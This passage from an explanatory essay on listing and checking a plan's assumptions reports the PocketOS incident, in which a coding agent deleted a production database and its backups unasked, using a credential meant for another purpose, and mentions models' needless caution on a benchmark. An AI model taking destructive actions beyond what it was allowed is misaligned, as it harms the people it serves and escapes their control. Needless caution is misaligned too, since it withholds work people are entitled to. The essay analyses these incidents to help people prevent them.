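CORE-100 uses forced choices about everyday errands, each written in a few sentences of English. The models tested date from July 2026 or earlier, and newer versions have replaced several of them. Some may also have been trained on the car-wash question, because it was widely shared.

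There is little evidence on later models. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, Claude Opus 4.8 chose to drive and explained that the car had to be at the car wash, but that is a single response. In another undated poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models chose to walk and 12 chose to drive. Neither poll includes a version where the car doesn't need to be at the car wash.

The best models in CORE-100 already acted on nearly every condition that applied, so their successors will probably miss few conditions in puzzles this short. There is less reason to expect needless caution to disappear, since Claude Opus 4.6 missed no conditions but still showed a good deal of it. None of these studies measured how complete a model's list is for a plan with dozens of steps, which is what a reviewer would most like to know.

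### Reading a model-written list

A condition that a model lists is worth checking, but listing it doesn't establish that the plan needs it, that it holds today, or that the later steps don't violate it. Each unnecessary entry also takes some of the reader's time.

If a condition is missing from the list, that is weak evidence that the plan doesn't depend on it. The evidence is weakest when the condition is that something must be in a particular place. In both the storage-key plan and the Cloudflare outage, a valid key existed, but the program that needed it didn't have it. For each step, a reviewer can work out where the necessary files, keys, people and devices must be when it begins, and compare the answer with the list.

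A company can also measure its own planner with pairs. For example, the planner could list the conditions for the nightly backup twice, once as the backup normally runs and once with the copy going to a disk in the same machine. The open firewall port matters only in the first version, so if it appears on both lists, the entry is boilerplate. Twenty such pairs, drawn from the company's past failures, would give a rough score. If the relevant condition appears on 18 of the 20 lists that need it and on 5 of the 20 that don't, selectivity is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. The planner should produce each list several times, with the full prompt it uses at work, because one correct answer doesn't show that it is reliable. Sonar's first answer about the car wash was also correct.

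## Choosing which conditions to put on the list

Working backward from failure, comparing past runs and asking a language model can each produce more conditions than a reviewer will read. For each condition, the planner has to decide whether to check it before acting, state it on the list for a reader to judge, or leave it to the default clause. An AI agent that deleted a company's live database in April 2026 had neither checked nor stated the condition that mattered most.

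### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to Friday, April 24. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described it that weekend in a long post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

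To delete a volume, the agent needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, and Crane didn't know that it could also delete volumes in production, the live system that customers use. The agent sent one command, which took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups on the same volume. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

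When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", and that it had neither checked whether the two environments shared the volume nor read Railway's documentation. The model produced this explanation afterwards, on request, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. But the deletion was safe only if the volume had no connection to production, and nothing in Crane's account suggests that anyone or anything checked this.

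Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full authority, but Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, limited to one workspace, project or environment, and concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also wrote that the backups disappeared with the volume, but Abdelwahab says Railway keeps further copies off site in case of disaster. Even if Abdelwahab is right on both points, PocketOS could not have relied on either. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything.

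### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

While helping the US Army plan 30 years ahead, the research organization RAND developed a method for choosing which assumptions deserve attention. The collapse of the Soviet Union had just shown how quickly the conditions behind a plan could change. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an important assumption as one whose negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. Dewar's later book of the same title calls such assumptions load-bearing.

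An assumption can be important without being load-bearing. The Army's plans assumed that it would fight alongside the forces of other nations, and it had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing to do so. But this assumption was not load-bearing, because the Army would operate the same way if it fought alone on some occasion. The plans also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective. That assumption was load-bearing, because the Army would have to rethink how it fought if the weapons were ineffective.

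The test works equally well on a deletion. Developers may care a lot whether the staging environment runs the same software version as production, though the answer would not affect a decision to delete a staging volume. But anyone who learned that the volume held production data would abandon the deletion.

To be worth listing, an assumption must also be vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. To find such events, the RAND researchers asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army now did. The questions showed which changes the experts thought could matter. The researchers had started with 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated in the Army's documents. They studied four in detail, pairing each with a change that would overturn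 it.

An agent's plan may cover only an afternoon. Railway might go out of business within ten years, but that doesn't plausibly threaten a command that takes nine seconds. Dewar and colleagues were mainly concerned with assumptions that hold today but might fail later. At PocketOS, however, the guess behind the deletion was wrong from the start. For short plans, "vulnerable" should therefore include conditions that may already be false.

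The researchers published a sample of the 23 assumptions and remarked that, in retrospect, only the unstated ones in that sample were arguably important. This is one study and the judgment is the researchers' own, but it suggests that a reviewer who only shortens the planner's list may be choosing among the wrong conditions, and should also apply the same test to conditions other people have found.

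### Signs and preparations

Dewar and colleagues identify the load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions, then attach signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions to them. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates that an assumption is becoming more or less secure. A shaping action is meant to control whether the assumption fails, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. For a picnic, nobody can do much to shape the weather, but clearing a space indoors is a hedge.

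One business example is the oil company Shell, which was considering a platform costing billions of dollars to extract natural gas from the North Atlantic. The investment depended on a high gas price, which could collapse if Western Europe dropped an informal agreement to buy no more than 35% of its gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners therefore watched for signs of Soviet reform, including the rise of particular politicians and economists. They also worked to reduce the platform's cost as a hedge.

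Signposts only help if they give enough warning. If an assumption can fail without warning, and nobody could respond quickly enough afterwards, Dewar and colleagues recommend considering acting immediately. Destructive commands from an agent are nearly always in this class. In September 2026, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that another coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, watching for trouble after the command has started is no use. PocketOS could only have acted beforehand, shaping the outcome by giving the agent a token that worked only in staging, and hedging by keeping a recent copy of the database with another provider.

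Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and they rely on Army planners having found theirs useful. The definitions are still worth borrowing because a reviewer can apply them in a few seconds. Asking "What would you do differently if this were false?" quickly rules out many entries.

### Conditions too certain or too doubtful to list

The European Commission's humanitarian aid office, ECHO, had a similar problem with aid projects, which depend on roads, governments and weather that no aid worker controls. ECHO's *Project Cycle Management*, a manual from 2003, contains a decision chart for these outside conditions. The planner first discards any that are unimportant, then deals with the others according to how likely they are to hold:

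| Will the condition hold? | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| Almost certainly | Leaves it off the list |
| Probably | Lists it as an assumption |
| Probably not | Redesigns the project to influence it, or, if that is impossible, judges the project not feasible |

The last row is the most useful for AI plans. Writing down a doubtful condition can make a bad plan look careful. *Assumptions* (2022), a training sheet from an EU-funded project, gives the example of a project that needs a law which doesn't exist and is very unlikely to pass. It advises redesigning the project or giving it up. The PocketOS agent needed the owner's consent to delete a volume and had no reason to think the owner had given it. That consent did not belong on a list of assumptions, so the agent should have added a step to ask for it.

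US joint military doctrine similarly requires an assumption to be logical, realistic and essential for planning to continue. These criteria stop planners from assuming away whatever would defeat them and keep out conditions that make no difference to the plan. Isakovic Suni (2022), in training slides for the European Commission, also limits assumptions to necessary conditions outside the project's control, and places each one beside the level of the project that depends on it. A list for an AI plan can do the same by giving each assumption the number of the step that depends on it.

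The first row of the chart is less safe, partly because people can be almost certain of something they haven't checked. Before the deletion, most people at PocketOS would presumably have been almost certain that a token for managing web domains couldn't destroy the production database. Crane wrote that the company would never have stored the token if it had known. Someone following the chart would have left the condition out, because the chart treats importance as yes or no and doesn't distinguish a condition whose failure wastes an hour from one whose failure destroys the business.

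ECHO's manual also has a checklist for reviewing the finished plan, which includes whether the assumptions are "realistic and complete". The chart removes some true and important conditions, so "complete" can only mean that the planner has put every known condition through the chart.

### What a check is worth

A short calculation takes account of how much is at stake. Let *p* be the chance that a condition is false, *r* the chance that a check reveals this in time, *L* the loss that the planner would then avoid, and *c* the cost of the check. Without the check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the planner pays *c* and still suffers the loss whenever the condition is false and the check misses it, so the expected cost is:

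c + p × (1 − r) × L

This is less than *p* × *L* exactly when:

p × r × L > c

Suppose that finding out which environments use a volume costs $1, that this check detects production data 95% of the time when it is present, and that deleting the production database would cost $200,000. The check is worth making if the chance of production data is above 1 in 190,000. An agent that is 99.99% sure the volume holds no production data should still check, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong is 19 times the threshold. Near-certainty justifies skipping a check only when the check is expensive or little is at stake.

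The value of *r* depends on whether the check could come out differently from the guess. If the agent just asks itself again whether the volume is confined to staging, it will probably repeat the guess, and *r* is close to zero. Asking Crane whether the token could delete production volumes would have been no better, since Crane believed it couldn't. Reading Railway's documentation or looking up the volume's connections would have given an answer that didn't depend on what the agent or Crane believed.

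The formula leaves out false alarms. A check that wrongly reports a problem causes a delay, and for a condition that nearly always holds, most alarms may be false. If 1% of checks on a healthy volume raise a false alarm, and each alarm costs $50 of somebody's time, false alarms add an average of 50 cents to each check. That hardly matters before a deletion, but it adds up if an agent runs the check before thousands of harmless steps.

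*L* should also include losses to other people, because a planner that counts only its own company's losses will make too few checks. The rental businesses did much of the work after the PocketOS deletion, though they had no part in the decision. The rule that requires the list should settle who bears such losses.

Reducing *L* is sometimes easier than checking more often. At the time of the incident, Railway let users restore a volume for 48 hours if they had deleted it through the website, but a deletion command from a program took effect at once. Abdelwahab reports that Railway now allows 48 hours in both cases. If a mistaken deletion then costs $500 in disruption instead of $200,000, the same $1 check is worthwhile only when the chance of production data is above 1 in 475. However, the plan now has a new load-bearing assumption that somebody will notice the mistake within two days.

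### Conditions that might not be needed

A planner can be unsure whether an action needs a condition at all, as well as whether the condition holds. For example, restoring a database onto a new server might require the same version of the database software, or a newer version might read the old files.

In *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, Garland and Lesh (2002) let the person who writes the rules for actions also declare where those rules are complete. One such declaration is that an action has no preconditions beyond those listed. Their program works backward through a plan and records a risk for every action without that declaration, because the action might have an unlisted precondition that is false when the plan reaches it. It also records a risk wherever an action might have an unlisted effect that undoes something a later action needs. It then ranks plans with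 fewer risks higher.

Garland and Lesh prove that a plan with no recorded risks will succeed if it succeeds in the model. This guarantee holds only if the declarations are true, and McCarthy's hawk makes it hard to see who could truthfully make such a declaration about a real boat. Comparing plans is more practical. To fix a credential mismatch, for example, an agent could replace the credential or delete a volume. Deleting the volume depends on many more unconfirmed assumptions, so an agent that compared the two plans would probably replace the credential. It is worth looking for a plan that needs fewer assumptions before drafting a long list of them.

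An unweighted count of risks treats unlikely and likely risks the same. Garland and Lesh also note that a plan can fail while another plan with all of its risks succeeds, because the other plan may contain a step that repairs the damage. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, object that such counts have only "tenuous heuristic connections" with the chance of success, and calculate that chance directly.

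Each possible precondition has a probability that the action really needs it. Every combination of needed and unneeded preconditions gives one complete version of the rules. The plan's robustness is the total probability of the versions in which it reaches its goal.

Suppose the restore may need the same software version, with probability 0.3, and may need an administrator account, with probability 0.1. The two are independent, and at present the new server has neither. There are four versions of the rules:

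| What the restore really needs | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | succeeds |
| Only the same software version | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | fails |
| Only the administrator account | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | fails |
| Both | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | fails |

The plan therefore succeeds with probability 0.63. If the planner installs the matching software version first, the restore fails only if it needs the account, and the probability rises to 0.9. Obtaining the account instead raises it only to 0.7. If there is time for only one, the software version should come first, unless it is much harder to arrange. The planner can make this choice without finding out whether the restore needs either of them.

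How much a possible precondition matters also depends on the rest of the plan. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the first of two actions may need a condition that is false, but the second may reach the goal anyway. If each possibility has probability 0.5, the plan succeeds with probability 0.75, because it fails only when the first action needs the condition and the second doesn't reach the goal. Raising the probability that the first action needs the condition to 0.9 lowers the plan's probability of success to 0.55. If the second action couldn't reach the goal, the probability of success would be only 0.1.

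Trying again doesn't help with this kind of doubt, just as it didn't help Thielscher's robot with a slippery block. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a gripper may have an internal fault that makes it fail with every heavy ball.

The multiplication in the table assumes that the conditions are independent. In the PocketOS case they weren't, because the command that deleted the volume also deleted the backups on it. Multiplying the small chance of deleting the wrong volume by the small chance of missing backups would have understated the risk of both happening together. When one event can make two conditions fail, the conditions should be marked as linked or combined into a single entry.

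Robustness also measures only whether a plan reaches its goal. Nguyen and colleagues assume that an action whose preconditions are unmet leaves the world unchanged, so every failure counts as equally bad. The command at PocketOS caused harm by doing exactly what Railway's system was built to do. For destructive steps, the size of the possible loss should therefore count for more than the chance that the step works.

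### The cost of a long list

A person has to read the list, and each entry leaves less attention for the others. So if each check costs a dollar, an expected loss of more than a dollar isn't always enough reason to list a condition.

Some evidence for this comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on such warnings in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Clinicians may have read the warnings they overrode, and the review points out that overriding may often be justified. Warnings also interrupt doctors as they work, while a reviewer reads a list of assumptions in one sitting. But the figures show that experts will dismiss most of what a system tells them when much of it is irrelevant. A closer parallel is Kaashoek and Zeldovich overlooking the bullet point about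 the crash proof in their own project's document.

A longer list can prevent less loss than a shorter one. Suppose a list has ten entries, each with an expected loss (*p* × *L*) of $500, and a reviewer recognizes a false entry 80% of the time. The list saves an average of 10 × 0.8 × $500 = $4,000. The planner then adds 30 entries with an expected loss of $10 each, and the reviewer, now tired, recognizes only half of the false entries. The longer list saves an average of 10 × 0.5 × $500 + 30 × 0.5 × $10 = $2,650. It would save more than the original only if the reviewer still recognized more than about 75% of false entries. No study cited here measures how fast attention falls as assumption lists grow, so an organization would have to test its own reviewers, for example by planting a false entry in lists of different lengths.

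An agent can check more conditions than it shows a person. For example, it can check 40 and list only the two that failed or that it couldn't settle. It should log the other 38, but they don't have to be on the list.

### Rare and disastrous conditions

A longer list is most justified when it adds conditions that almost always hold but whose failure would be ruinous. Dewar and colleagues think the right way to shorten a list is to rank assumptions by importance multiplied by probability, but they advise against doing this early. A few years before they wrote, a planner might well have removed the possibility that the threat to Western Europe would disappear because it seemed so unlikely, and then the threat did disappear. They think 2,000 assumptions are "clearly too many", but short of such extremes they would rather keep a doubtful entry, and they want the organization's leaders to help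 decide whether to remove one.

Estimates for rare events are also too rough for the formula to be much help. If a failure would cost $10 million and its probability is somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, a check that works 90% of the time is worth between $9 and $900. If the check costs $100, the formula can't show whether it is worth the money. Even with exact estimates, an average is a poor guide for a small company that one such loss would close, since the company would not survive to benefit from the money it saved on other occasions.

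If the size of a possible loss were enough to put a condition on the list, the list would never end, because anyone can invent a disaster. McCarthy's sea monster, for example, would be catastrophic for the rowers. There should also be a known way for the condition to fail, as there is for a token with too much authority. Where many rare causes lead to the same loss, one hedge is better than an entry for each cause. A recent copy of the database with another provider protects against a mistaken agent, a fault in Railway's software and a fire. The list then needs only one entry about the copy, which should actually be checked because protection against all three depends on it.

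### Eight conditions for one deletion

The table applies these tests to the step that the PocketOS agent took, as if it had stopped to write a list first. All the numbers are invented for illustration. The effort for each check is the time it would take an engineer or an agent.

| Condition | Chance it is false (*p*) | Chance of catching it (*r*) | Loss avoided (*L*) | *p* × *r* × *L* | Cost | Treatment |
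|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production does not use the volume | 2% | 95% | $200,000 | $3,800 | $1 | check |
| The owner wants the volume deleted | 50% | 95% | $2,000 | $950 | $5 | check |
| Deleting the volume will cure the mismatch | 60% | 50% | $300 | $90 | $5 | check |
| A recent copy will survive the deletion | 30% | 80% | $200 | $48 | $10 | check |
| The agent may use the domain token for this | 50% | 80% | $200 | $80 | $1 | state |
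| No colleague needs the test data on the volume | 10% | 70% | $1,000 | $70 | $1 | state |
| Railway's system will accept the command | 0.1% | 90% | $1 | under 1 cent | 1 cent | default |
| Railway will delete this volume and no other | 1 in 10 million | 10% | $200,000 | under 1 cent | $500 | default |

The expected loss for the surviving copy looks small because the copy matters only if the deletion is a mistake. If the first check catches 95% of cases with production data, it misses production data in 1 in 1,000 deletions (2% × 5%), so the expected loss is a thousandth of $200,000, or $200. Checking for the copy is still worth the $10 it costs. If the agent skipped the first check, the expected loss for the copy would be 20 times as high.

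The third condition also fails a test that comes before any arithmetic. If the condition is probably false, the plan goes back for redesign under ECHO's chart. The agent would then look for another way to fix the credential, and the remaining conditions would no longer matter, so it makes sense to check this one first.

The agent can't easily settle the two conditions marked "state", but a person at PocketOS can. Here *r* is the chance that the reader objects when the condition is false, and the cost is the time it takes to read a sentence. Stating a condition works only if the reader knows more about it than the planner does. Listing "This token cannot affect production" would have been useless, because Crane believed it too. But Crane would probably have objected at once to "I will use the token that manages our web domains", knowing what the token was for.

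If Railway's system rejects the command, nothing is lost and the agent finds out immediately, so the plan doesn't need to state that condition. The last condition will rarely fail, but its failure would be a disaster. PocketOS has no practical way to test Railway's deletion software, and the surviving copy already protects against such a failure.

Asking the owner for approval is the natural occasion to state the rest:

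> I want to delete volume 3d2c42fb to fix the credential mismatch in staging. Railway lists no production service that uses this volume, and last night's copy of its data is stored with another provider. I would use the token that manages our web domains. I am assuming nobody needs the test data on the volume. I will not delete it until you reply.

The last sentence matters as much as the others, but PocketOS could not have relied on the agent to follow it. By the agent's account, its instructions already prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Crane concluded that such limits have to be built into the tokens and the systems that carry out deletions, where an agent cannot choose to ignore them. If the token had worked only in staging, the same wrong guess would have deleted some test data at most.

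## Estimating the risk from conditions left off the list

Some of the conditions a planner leaves under the default clause will turn out to be false, however well the planner chooses which ones to state. Anyone approving the plan needs at least a rough idea of how often that happens. They can't tell from the list alone whether five stated assumptions cover nearly all the risk or very little of it. Psychologists have found that people who read such a list give far too little weight to what it omits.

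### The car that won't start

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. It used a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, for a car that fails to start. Six branches covered the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief. The seventh was "all other problems". A group of 93 students saw the full tree and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

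Two smaller groups of students saw trees with three branches missing and were warned that the branches shown probably didn't cover every possibility. Students who allowed for the missing branches would have moved those branches' share of the failures to "all other problems". The researchers also showed one of the pruned trees to professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table gives the average estimates for that tree, in failures per 100.

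| | Students, full tree | Students, pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | missing | 10.8 | missing |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | missing | 24.8 | missing |
| Mischief | 5.1 | missing | 2.5 | missing |
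| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| Correct figure for "all other problems" | | 46.8 | | 44.1 |

With the full tree, students attributed 39 failures in 100 to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. When those branches were missing, only about 6 of the 39 moved to "all other problems", and the rest went to the battery, the fuel system and the engine. The other pruned tree left out the battery, the fuel system and the engine instead. Those branches accounted for 53 failures in 100 in the full tree, and about 15 of the 53 moved to "all other problems".

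Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students with the same tree moved 16%. But the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, and those with the pruned tree still gave "all other problems" less than half of what they should have.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. If reviewers of plans react the same way, a planner can make a plan look safer by listing fewer conditions.

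### Thinking of more causes

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) found that the general cause of the underestimate was availability. People judge a cause to be common when examples come to mind easily, and a missing branch doesn't bring any to mind. Ambiguity made the underestimate worse where a cause could fit under more than one branch, as a corroded wire might. Students who trusted the diagram also had some reason to leave little for the rest, because whoever draws a fault tree should know the main causes. The paper tested this explanation by varying how credible the tree's cover story was, and could trace none of the underestimate to credibility.

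If people neglect missing causes because those causes don't come to mind, asking them to think of some should help. In 1988, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found the same neglect among hospitality managers. Having the managers produce more causes reduced the neglect but didn't eliminate it.

However, asking people for many causes can lower their estimate of the causes left out. In an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who produced more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who produced fewer. They apparently took the difficulty of producing more as a sign that few other causes existed. Further experiments found this effect in people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. A pruned tree also biased the more knowledgeable people less, though they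 still didn't fully correct for it.

A reviewer should therefore ask someone who runs the system to name a few more causes, preferably before that person sees the planner's list. None of these experiments tested language models, so it is unclear whether a model would also underestimate the risk from causes missing from its own list.

### Whether a probability can cover unnamed causes

McCarthy doubted that probabilities could replace defaults. In the *Missionaries and Cannibals* section of his 1980 paper, he considers the suggestion to simply call the bridge improbable. He replies that the whole situation, with its peculiar cannibals, can't be regarded as having a probability, so it is hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given that situation.

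Assigning probabilities requires a sample space, meaning a set of possible outcomes. McCarthy's main objection is that people settle on the normal picture, with a sound boat and no sea monster, before they consider the other possibilities, let alone how probable those are. Some other kind of reasoning has to supply the normal picture, and he proposed circumscription for this purpose.

*In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) defines a probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes a statement, given particular evidence. This answers the point about the cannibals, because a belief doesn't require a record of similar riverbanks. Cheeseman regards logic as an approximation to probability, in which people treat a sufficiently probable statement as certain because logic is easier to use. On this view, "all birds fly unless proved otherwise" should be "most birds fly", which is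 one piece of evidence about whether a particular bird flies.

The approximation is poor when a plan relies on many defaults. Suppose that 100 unlisted conditions each hold with probability 99.9%, independently. The probability that they all hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so the plan fails about one time in ten even though each default is reasonable on its own. Circumscription would still yield the conclusion that nothing prevents the plan from working, without showing the accumulated risk.

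Pearl (1988), in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, compares reasoning with exceptions to crossing a minefield with a postcard-sized map, which has no room for every mine but can show which areas are more dangerous. A probability can similarly summarize exceptions without listing each one. In *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, a neighbor, John, has promised to phone a homeowner if the burglar alarm goes off. When it does, he phones with probability 0.9. The other 0.1 covers his being out to lunch, on vacation or temporarily deaf, a helicopter passing overhead, and any number of other circumstances.

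The example shows that a number can stand for exceptions nobody has named, but someone still has to find the number. Without other information, Cheeseman recommends spreading belief evenly over the possibilities. This requires knowing the possibilities, and he leaves finding them to logic. He also acknowledges that this approach assumes the current information is complete, which is very close to McCarthy's default. Pearl warns that summaries of exceptions don't combine as simply as logical rules do. We can know how often each of two rules has exceptions without knowing how the exceptions interact when both rules apply.

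McCarthy's objection is strongest against someone who must imagine the obstacles before assigning probabilities to them. John's neighbor has only two outcomes to consider, a call or no call, and could estimate the probability of each from a record of past alarms. A company can likewise estimate how often a plan fails by counting its failed and successful runs. A plan needs its default clause as well as this estimate, because the estimate won't show how to cross the river or which new fact should stop the crossing.

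### Causes that have not appeared yet

Good-Turing estimation uses records of past failures to estimate what share of future failures will have a new cause. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a company has recorded the causes of 200 failed backups, and 12 of those failures had a cause that appears only once in the records. The estimate is that 12/200, or 6%, of future failures will have a cause not yet seen.

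We can see why by removing each failure from the file in turn and looking for its cause among the other 199. The cause will be missing in exactly 12 cases, those whose cause appears only once in the file. A failure picked at random from the file therefore has a 6% chance of having a cause that none of the others share. If the next failure comes from the same source as the others, the chance that its cause is new to the file should also be about 6%.

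In symbols, let pᵢ be the probability that a failure has cause *i*, and let *N* be the number of recorded failures. The expected number of causes that appear exactly once is:

E[N₁] = Σ N · pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

Dividing by *N* gives:

E[N₁] / N = Σ pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

Each term on the right is the probability that a failure has cause *i* and that none of *N* − 1 other failures had it. The sum is therefore the probability that a failure's cause does not appear in a file of *N* − 1 other failures. The sum includes every cause, even those nobody has thought of, but the company only has to count the causes that appear once.

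The 6% is a share of failures, not of backups. If the 200 failures occurred in 10,000 backups, the chance that a given backup will fail from a new cause is 12/10,000, or about 1 in 830. The 6% is also a rough estimate, because it depends on only 12 causes. The true share could easily be 3% or 10%.

The assumption list may include causes that have never occurred, because someone thought of them while working backward from failure, and it may omit causes that have occurred many times. Suppose 30 of the 200 failures came from familiar causes that the planner left out to keep the list short. Unlisted causes then account for about 15% of all failures through these familiar causes, plus up to 6% through new ones.

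The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides the causes. Many failures may share the cause "the disk was full", but if the company also records which disk was full and which program filled it, almost every failure has its own cause and the estimate approaches 100%. The categories should be about as broad as the entries on the assumption list, so that a "new" cause is one that would need a new entry.

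### A long run without failure

Some tasks have never failed, so there are no causes to count. A long record of success still limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

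(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This means that if the rate were 1% or more, 300 runs would all succeed at most about 5% of the time.

The simple ratio of failures to runs would give a failure rate of 0/300, or zero. Cheeseman criticizes this ratio because, after a single successful trial, it implies certain success next time. The rule of three avoids this error, but its 1% is an upper limit, and the actual rate may be much lower.

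The rule covers failures from any cause, so it also puts an upper limit on the risk from unlisted conditions. But a run counts toward the total only if somebody would have noticed a failure. A backup program may report success after writing a file that nobody can restore, so 300 such reports are no evidence that the files can be restored. If one failure occurs in 300 runs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, which gives a limit of about 1.6%.

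A clean record is much less reassuring when a failure would be disastrous. If a failure costs $200,000, a 1% failure rate means an expected loss of $2,000 per run. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 1 in 10,000, a company would need 30,000 runs without a failure, or 82 years of nightly backups.

### When past runs are a poor guide

Both estimates assume that the next run resembles the recorded ones. If the company moves its backups to a new server, 300 successes on the old one no longer give an upper bound for the failure rate. Even if the equipment stays the same, the demands on it can change. A record that runs from February to November doesn't cover the period when the company closes its accounts for the year, when the database may be at its busiest. People tend to overlook this kind of gap. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people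 managing property on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of the losses they needed to worry about.

Runs can also depend on one another. Suppose a company backs up 300 servers on the same night, and every backup succeeds. The rule of three gives a limit of 1%, but all 300 runs used the same network and the same version of the program, so they amount to a single test for a fault in either. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the control cables for five emergency cooling systems were close together, and one fire damaged all five.

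Dependence between failures also distorts the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose 100 of the 200 recorded backup failures happened during one network outage. If we count the outage as a single event, it is another cause that has occurred only once. The record then has 13 such causes among 101 events, and the estimate rises from 6% to 13%.

A novel action has no record. An agent may have run thousands of harmless commands before it deletes its first volume, but those don't count as runs of a deletion, and with *n* = 0 the rule of three gives no limit. The best substitute is often the record of similar projects. According to Slovic and colleagues, about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir first fills, yet engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure for a new dam. After the Teton Dam collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed the unwarranted confidence of engineers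 who were certain they had solved the many problems that arose during construction. Had they considered the 1 in 300 rate, they would at least have been reminded that dams also fail for reasons that weren't on their list of known problems.

Past frequencies are least useful for estimating the risk of an attack. An attacker looks for a condition that nobody is checking and makes it fail, so 300 quiet nights don't limit the chance of an attack tonight. A milder version of this problem can arise without malice. If an AI planner writes fifty plans and submits the one with the lowest estimated risk, it will tend to pick a plan whose risk it has underestimated. The risk reported for that plan should come from a record of how previously selected plans turned out, rather than from the estimate used to select it.

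### Numbers that come from judgment

When there is no usable record, people may still estimate the risk, but their estimates will often be too precise. Slovic and colleagues report experiments in which people gave a range that they thought had a 98% chance of containing an unknown quantity. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but it did so 20% to 50% of the time. In a study by Hynes and Vanmarcke, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. If the ranges had been as reliable as intended, and the engineers' errors independent, all seven would have missed in only one of 128 such studies on average.

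A detailed analysis doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was a multimillion-dollar attempt to estimate the chance of a core melt. Three years later, official reviewers were certain that the study had understated its margins of error, but added, "We cannot say by how much." They gave several reasons, including inadequate data and poor statistics. A planner that adds up the probabilities of the faults it has listed can produce an equally impressive figure, but that figure will omit the risk from unlisted faults.

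### Reporting the remainder in a plan

An example from Cheeseman shows why a plan should give the evidence for its estimate. Someone wants to know the probability that the next digit from a black box will be a 7. Before seeing any digits, the sensible answer is 0.1. After 10,000 digits, with each of the ten appearing 1,000 times in no noticeable order, the answer is still 0.1, but further evidence is likely to change it less. Cheeseman measures the likely change with a standard deviation, which is large at first and about 0.003 after the 10,000 digits.

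If a decision has to be made now, he argues, the single number is enough. If there is an option to gather more evidence first, the decision-maker also needs to know how much that evidence could change. Reviewers of plans usually have this option, since they can ask for a rehearsal or a further search. A plan that reports "1%" should therefore state what the 1% counts, which records it comes from, and which circumstances those records don't cover. For the nightly backup, it might read:

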